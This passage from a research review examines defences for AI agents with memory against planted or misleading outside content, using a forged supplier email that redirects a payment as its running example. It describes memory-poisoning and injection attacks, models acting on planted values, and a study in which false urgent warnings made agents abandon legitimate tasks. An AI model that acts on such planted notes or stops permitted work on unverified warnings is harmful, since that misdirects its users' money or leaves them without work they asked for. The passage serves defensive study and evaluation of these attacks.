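The agent sees the same two reports in both cases, so any single probability it assigns will be wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in one case or the other.

Similar wording is a poor guide to copying. Bara tested a program that grouped reports by how alike they sounded. Changing the reports' style shifted the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources shifted it by only 0.04. Maxwell built a filter that counts copies of the same news story as one source. It recognised every copy after light editing, 40% of copies after about 30% of the text had changed, and none after moderate restructuring.

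Bara also measured how miscounting sources affects an agent's confidence. A small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue, and a program combined the estimates into a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained the true figure 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, treated as independent, that fell to 26.3%. Treating estimates as independent worked well when 16 estimates came from 16 separate memos, and the range contained the true figure 92.7% of the time.

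Correcting for the shared memo kept the figure at 85% or higher, but still not always near 95%, because copies of one model also tend to misread a memo in the same way. However many agents read it, the variance of their combined estimate can't fall below

σ² + γν²

where σ² is the variance of the memo's own error, ν² is the variance of the model's reading errors and γ is the correlation between those errors. Bara's estimates are about 2,519, 5,108 and 0.72. On a scale where the average company's revenue is 500, one reading is then typically off by about 87, and an unlimited number of readings by about 79. The extra agents add almost nothing.

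*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the warning to agents that share a document collection or an upstream tool. It also reports that models adopt a wrong answer from outside more readily when they already found it plausible, so the errors most likely to spread are those a model was already inclined to make.

The system in *Grading the Narrators* (2026) gives a claim no extra credit when its sources share an upstream source or a model family. This is better than counting reports, and a runtime that had recorded the overnight upload could apply the same rule to the bank's list. But as Bara points out, provenance can't rule out that two sources share an unrecorded source. For example, the clerk who typed in the number may not have recorded that it came from an email.

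### False conclusions from true statements

Accurate sources can mislead too. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true fragments of news so that agents would infer something the fragments didn't establish. One set of posts about the 2014 Sydney siege mentioned hostages in a café and a count of 13 people. An agent concluded that there were 13 hostages, although the posts didn't say that all 13 people were hostages.

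In a test using 1,090 rumours from six news events, 12 of the 14 models accepted the unsupported claim more than 65% of the time. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five agents voted or when another model reviewed their reports together with the original posts. Some of the rumours may have been true, so these figures measure how often models accepted claims without sufficient evidence, not how often they were wrong.

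Every fragment in such an attack could have perfect provenance. A public register might show that the supplier has merged with another firm, and the bank might confirm that 4471 is a valid account in the merged firm's name. Both could be true while the supplier still expects payment into 1182. A gate that only checks whether 4471 appears in two trusted sources might count the bank's confirmation as one of them, even though the bank hasn't said that this supplier's invoices should be paid into that account.

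Hu and colleagues tried a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim, without the agent's added assumptions. Giving agents its assessment made their decisions 5.6 to 29 percentage points more accurate. The equivalent rule for payments would require at least one trusted source to state who owns the account and what it is for.

### What the company can find out about account 4471

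Because the runtime carries out the agent's actions, it can show that the agent called the number on file, that it asked the bank to pay £4,800 to account 4471, and which documents it gave each tool. None of this depends on whether the email was convincing. The company still needs evidence of who controls account 4471 from someone in a position to know, because that is a fact about the world outside the runtime.

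A small test payment can provide some evidence that the account belongs to the supplier. The owner sends a random amount under a pound to account 4471, phones the supplier on the old number and asks how much arrived. A thief who controls the account could answer correctly by email, so the owner must ask on the old number. If the supplier's staff can name the exact amount, they can almost certainly see the account. If they have received nothing, the company has lost less than a pound.

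The test wouldn't expose a dishonest bookkeeper at the supplier who gave out a personal account and also answered the phone. It also wouldn't show whether the supplier had done the work on the invoice. The company can still limit its loss by capping payments to a new account until the supplier's own statement shows that it received the first one.

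## What enforcement adds to labels, and what it costs

A gate that refuses to act on untrusted notes makes work for the owner, who has to approve or supply the genuine values it blocks. That work may be unnecessary if the model already declines to pay an account labelled as coming from an outside email. Zhan and colleagues found that most recent models respected such labels, but didn't compare labels with a gate. Most studies of gates counted the attacks that gates stopped and gave less attention to the burden on users.

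### Six models and the same planted notes

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Radhika Motwani tested both approaches on the same work, using six models current in November 2026. Each run simulates 60 sessions of an office assistant that keeps details about twenty invented companies, such as which account to pay. The user states 20 of these details directly. Another 15 are genuine but arrive only in outside documents, as a supplier's new account might. The attacker plants 30 more items in outside documents, ten of each kind:

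- an instruction to copy material to an outside address
- a value that contradicts one the user gave
- a value for a detail the user never gave.

Between 1 and 40 sessions later, the user makes a request that depends on the same detail. Five runs per model give 150 planted items.

Without a defence, the agent's notes don't record where their content came from. In the labels condition, the runtime marks whatever the model writes after reading an outside document as untrusted. The model sees the mark but can ignore it. In the enforced condition, an untrusted note can't trigger an action. If the agent proposes to pay an account named in such a note, the runtime shows a simulated user the account and its source. This user approves every genuine account and one planted account in ten.

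| Model | Planted items saved | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The undefended models differed mainly in what they saved. Llama saved something from every planted document. The other five models saved something from only 12% of the documents with a blunt instruction to ignore earlier settings, but from 53% of those that simply stated a new value.

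When labels were visible and models had both a trusted and an untrusted note, they chose the trusted one in all 990 cases where they used either. The models differed when they had only an untrusted note, as with a new supplier whose account the owner never typed in. For requests with an outside effect, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku used such a note in none of 566 cases, while Llama used it in 347 of 349. Of OpenAI's two models, Luna used the untrusted note 10% of the time and Terra 68%. A company therefore can't tell from the vendor whether a model will follow labels, and Motwani warns that an update could change a model's behavior.

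Attacks succeeded under enforcement only when the simulated user approved a planted value. When that user approved half of the planted values instead of a tenth, the attack success rate rose to 15% for Llama and 4% for Terra. It stayed at zero for Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku because they never proposed a planted value for the user to approve. Labels and enforcement therefore work well together, since a careful model protects a user who approves carelessly, and the gate provides protection when a model ignores labels.

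For the three careful models, enforcement lowered attack success by at most one point. This is weak evidence that these models don't need enforcement, because the planted texts were fixed templates that nobody had tuned to the labels.

### The price of an outside fact

Motwani then removed the planted items to see how much the defences interfere with the agent's work when nobody is attacking. The first three columns of figures show how often the agent completed a request correctly without involving the user. The last three show what happened to the remaining requests under enforcement.

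| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | User confirmed a value | Model asked the user | Detail missing from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% | 0% | 13% | 1% |
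| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 9% | 5% |

All six models reach 86% under enforcement because of how the test works. Each run has 15 genuine outside facts, and each fact costs one exchange with the user when an action first depends on it. With 105 requests in a run, that comes to

15 / 105 ≈ 14%

Only the form of the exchange depends on the model. Llama proposes the untrusted value and the runtime prompts the user to confirm it, while Sonnet prompts the user itself. Sometimes the detail is missing because the model never saved it or because the note, being untrusted, expired after 20 sessions. After the exchange, the runtime stores the answer as the user's own statement, so the user isn't asked again.

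The number of questions therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent relies on, not on how many requests it handles. A company that learns 15 suppliers' accounts by email and then makes 1,000 payments would face questions on 15 of them, or 1.5%. An agent that books a different hotel from a different website every time would need to ask on almost every booking.

Louck's TMA-NM would require more work from the owner for repeated payments, because each approval works only once. The owner would have to approve every invoice unless two independent sources confirmed the account.

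### Why careful models kept asking

Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed 11 to 16 percentage points fewer requests on their own with labels alone than with enforcement, which seems backwards, since enforcement adds restrictions. The cause was the way the agent merged its notes every five sessions. In the supplier's case, it would work like this:

1. The owner asks for a payment. The model finds only an untrusted note of account 7730, from the supplier's honest email, and asks for the account.
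2. The owner replies with 7730, and the runtime stores the reply as trusted.
3. At the next consolidation, the agent merges the reply with the note from the email. The merged note takes the lower trust level and the earlier expiry date.
4. The owner asks for another payment. The model again finds only an untrusted note, and asks again.

In the labels condition, 55 of Sonnet's 130 exchanges with the user were about something the user had already supplied, as were 80 of Gemini's 155 and 54 of Haiku's 129. Llama avoided this by using the untrusted notes without asking.

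Denning's rule labels the merged note correctly, since part of it came from outside, but the notes should not have been merged. The enforced version keeps trusted and untrusted notes separate. Across all its attack-free runs, the user supplied a detail 354 times and never had to repeat one.

Merging also lets an attacker do damage without being believed. When a planted note about a supplier is merged with the owner's record of the account, the record can become untrusted and expire. Under attack, the detail Sonnet needed was missing in 12% of requests with labels alone and 2% with enforcement.

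This is a first measurement of the overhead. Motwani wrote the tasks, and each fact has an exact topic name, so the agent never has to search for it as a real memory system would. The simulated user always knows the right answer and gives it immediately. The labels are also coarse, because one outside document taints everything the model writes in that session. A system that traced each fact separately would probably ask the user less often.

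### Provenance as a ranking score

Some memory systems try to avoid both refusals and questions by using provenance only to rank notes. Trusted notes rank higher, but the model can still see untrusted ones. Arulnidhi Karunanidhi, who develops one such system, Aegis, tested it in *Utility Under Attack* by planting three false statements about each of 120 questions. For example, one planted conversation gave the user's number of playlists as 15 when it was 20.

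Aegis screens each note before storing it. In a separate test, its full screening caught 83% of injected instructions, but it refused none of the 360 false statements, because they contained no instructions to catch. That left the ranking to deal with them:

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust + other terms

Similarity measures how closely the note matches the question. Trust is 0 for untrusted notes and 0.7 for notes from the user's own conversations. If the other terms are equal, a trusted note stays ahead only while the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is less than

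0.7 × wₜ / wₛ

With the weights Aegis shipped with, wₛ = 0.60 and wₜ = 0.15, this margin is 0.175. The false statements had an advantage of 0.32 because they echoed the wording of the questions. Raising wₜ to 0.35 and lowering wₛ to 0.45 widens the margin to 0.544, enough to offset that advantage.

The wider margin also shuts out honest notes. Suppose the owner asks for the supplier's account, and the store holds these three notes, with made-up similarities:

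| Note | Similarity | Trust | Score, original weights | Score, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old account, from the owner | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| The new account, from an email | 0.82 | 0 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| The supplier's opening hours, from the owner | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.285 | 0.380 |

Whether the email is genuine or forged, it ranks first under the original weights and below the opening hours under the new ones. Only the top 15 notes reach the model, and a store with hundreds of notes will usually contain 15 trusted ones that are slightly relevant.

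Karunanidhi confirmed this using a store with no planted entries, in which the genuine answers carried the untrusted label. Without the trust term, the system found the evidence for 99% of questions and answered 86% correctly. With the new weights, it found the evidence for none and answered 4% correctly. Most of the time the model abstained, which is better than making up an answer. This is an extreme case, but a company that gives one honest source too low a trust label would lose that source's facts in the same way.

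The new weights raised accuracy under attack from 30% to 47.5% in the original test. In a store where most of the untrusted notes were harmless, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%, but none of those harmless notes contained an answer, so hiding them lost no useful answers.

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the trust term with a quota that limits untrusted notes to a fixed number of the 15 places. Nobody has tested this. A quota would keep an honest email in view, but an attacker could plant enough notes to fill it.

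### Permissions lost to a source filter

Deleting notes from unsuitable sources is stricter than ranking them lower. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) tested deletion on memories of who may do what in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*. In their tests, which have no attacker, one model reads a company's history in stages and keeps a record of current permissions, and another model later acts on that record.

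In one example, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then later restricts the permission to lunches. A purchasing system lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". One model copies that category into the permission record, and a second model orders the refreshments. In matched trials, agents acted on false permissions like this 99% of the time. When the researchers replaced the faulty record with a correct one, agents took the unauthorized action in one of 390 trials.

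A filter then kept a permission only if everyone it cited as a source was entitled to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%. The filter deleted valid permissions because they also cited a colleague who couldn't grant them. This resembles the merging problem in Motwani's test, since one untrusted source spoils a note that a trusted source fully supports. The filter also let some false permissions through, because a record can cite the right approver but misstate what that person approved.

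Rebuilding the record from the full history every three stages worked better, cutting unauthorised actions to between 0.7% and 6.6% in the three kinds of work tested. Legitimate actions stayed about the same or increased. However, the model that kept the record had to process up to three times as much text, and the benefit can fade quickly. In one run, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% just after a rebuild but 48.1% after two ordinary updates. Rebuilding corrects an agent's misreadings, but it doesn't protect against a forged email in the history, because the agent will read the forgery again.

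### Planning to ask less often

Aashish Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison overstates the drawbacks of enforcement. It compares a gated agent that gets no human help with an undefended agent that acts freely. But many real agents ask for approval before every consequential action, because their developers have no reliable way to tell which actions are safe. A gated agent requires less human work than these agents because it asks for approval only when an action breaks a rule.

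Prudentia is an agent built on FIDES. Its planning model has access to the data labels and each tool's rules, so it can search for a sequence of actions that needs no user approval. Before it opens a hidden piece of untrusted text, it must output a reason and a list of its planned next actions. It can also prompt the user to endorse the text itself. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

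The table gives results for OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Approvals needed on completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48 | 24% |
| Asks only when an action breaks a rule | 32 | 36% |
| FIDES | 19 | 50% |
| Prudentia | 17 | 59% |

Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was larger with o4-mini. Prudentia required 19 approvals and FIDES 37, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%). Both language models are now old.

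The approvals in this count vary in scope. Endorsing an email makes everything in it trusted, so if one of the ten tasks is a payment to account 4471, the same click allows the payment too. Approving each action takes longer but shows the owner the account number. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that a person would catch every attack that reached them.

### How carefully people approve

That assumption is doubtful. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising an agent gradually makes people worse at supervising. People stop reading requests closely after approving many routine ones, and they lose the skill to spot errors when they no longer do the underlying work. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" among industrial plant operators in 1983. The 2026 article is a position paper that draws mainly on research into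 other kinds of automation, so it doesn't show how quickly the effect sets in with agents.

Direct evidence on agents supports the same conclusion, though much of it is thin. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched prompts off, and in 31, some of them the same cases, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure, so if a system learned from their past approvals, some of those approvals would reflect fatigue.

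Showing people fewer permission prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money. These rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9.

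The group with rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, by about 20 percentage points. It let through about 60% of them, which implies that people asked to approve every action let through roughly 40%. Members of the group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, they approved 133 when prompted. The groups' interfaces differed in several ways, so the number of prompts may not explain the gap. The agent also exceeded its task without an attacker's involvement, but an attacker would presumably try to make a request look at least as reasonable.

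An attentive owner can make a mistake too. If the agent asks for the supplier's account, the owner may look it up in the mailbox, find the forged email and type in 4471. The runtime then stores 4471 as the owner's own statement, with full authority and no expiry date. Motwani lists this among the things an ideal simulated user can't show. A confirmation request that names the email as the source is safer than an open question, because the owner can see where the number came from.

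### Warnings that stop honest payments

An attacker can also exploit a gate that blocks actions when in doubt. The attacker can try to block a payment, rather than redirect it, by sending a false notice that the supplier is under investigation and should not be paid. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) tested this with 51 tasks that an agent ought to complete. In one version of each task, a document also contained an urgent but unverified notice to stop all work on the item. The table shows how often the agent completed the clean version but not the one with the notice.

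| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that puts caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Telling the agents to be careful made the attack work better on all three models. Gemini completed 96% of the clean tasks with either prompt, so a developer who tested only clean tasks would have seen no harm in the cautious prompt. GPT-5.4 completed fewer clean tasks when told to be cautious, so the warning doesn't explain all of its failures.

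Xiao's remedy labels each record with its source and tells the agent to check a warning before obeying it. The agent should stop if a trusted record confirms the risk or if the document contains something harmful, such as confidential data. Otherwise it should carry on. Compared with the cautious prompt, the remedy raised completion in 15 document tasks with false warnings from 13% to 100% for Gemini, from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. When an attacker forged the label on the warning, the agents mostly still checked the official records and carried on.

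The remedy helped less on publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4's completion rate rose only from 31% to 38%. In seven publishing tasks with confidential material, GPT-5.4 leaked it three times with the remedy and twice with the ordinary prompt, while the other two models leaked less often with the remedy. The labels were also correct by design, and nothing outside the model enforced the rule.

The principle fits payments well, since an unverified email shouldn't be able to release money or block it. Wrongly releasing a payment is worse than wrongly blocking one, though, because the company can usually make a delayed payment the next day but may never recover money sent to a thief. It would make sense for an unverified warning to trigger a quick check of the company's own records, and to hold the payment only if that check finds a problem.

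### Making approvals rarer and harder to wave through

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to keep people alert, most of which nobody has yet tested on agents. Several would suit the owner approving payments:

- **Deciding first.** The owner enters the account from the company's own file before seeing the agent's value.
- **Planted errors.** The system occasionally shows a wrong account that it would never pay. An owner who approves it needs a break or more training.
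- **Separate roles.** The person who approves a payment isn't the one who benefits from getting it done quickly.
- **Batches.** The owner reviews related payments together instead of answering a stream of separate prompts.

Records of how attentively people work can become surveillance, and people tend to dislike tools that slow them down.

Narrower permissions have a little more evidence behind them. *Options, Not Clicks* describes ConLeash, in which "Always Allow" covers only a limited set of actions. For example, the owner could always allow payments below £5,000 to account 1182, and a payment to account 4471 would still need approval. Even someone who clicks just to dismiss the prompt therefore authorises much less. Participants granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as with an ordinary prompt, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash.

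Users can also share the work of approving items. In PerMIT, an item that enough people have confirmed needs no further approval. Jiang and colleagues simulated 120 users with 122 shared items, two of them poisoned. Sharing reduced the average number of approvals per user by 2.36, or 38%. Raising the number of confirmations required from 3 to 14 lowered the calculated upper limit on the risk by a factor of 58 and added only 0.64 approvals per user. The simulated reviewers had preset error rates, and nobody has measured how much effort real people would put in.

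Account numbers would be a hard test for shared approval, because a thief who takes over a supplier's mailbox can write to all of its customers at once. If ten customers believe the message and confirm the thief's account number, the eleventh customer's agent will pay into that account without asking anyone.
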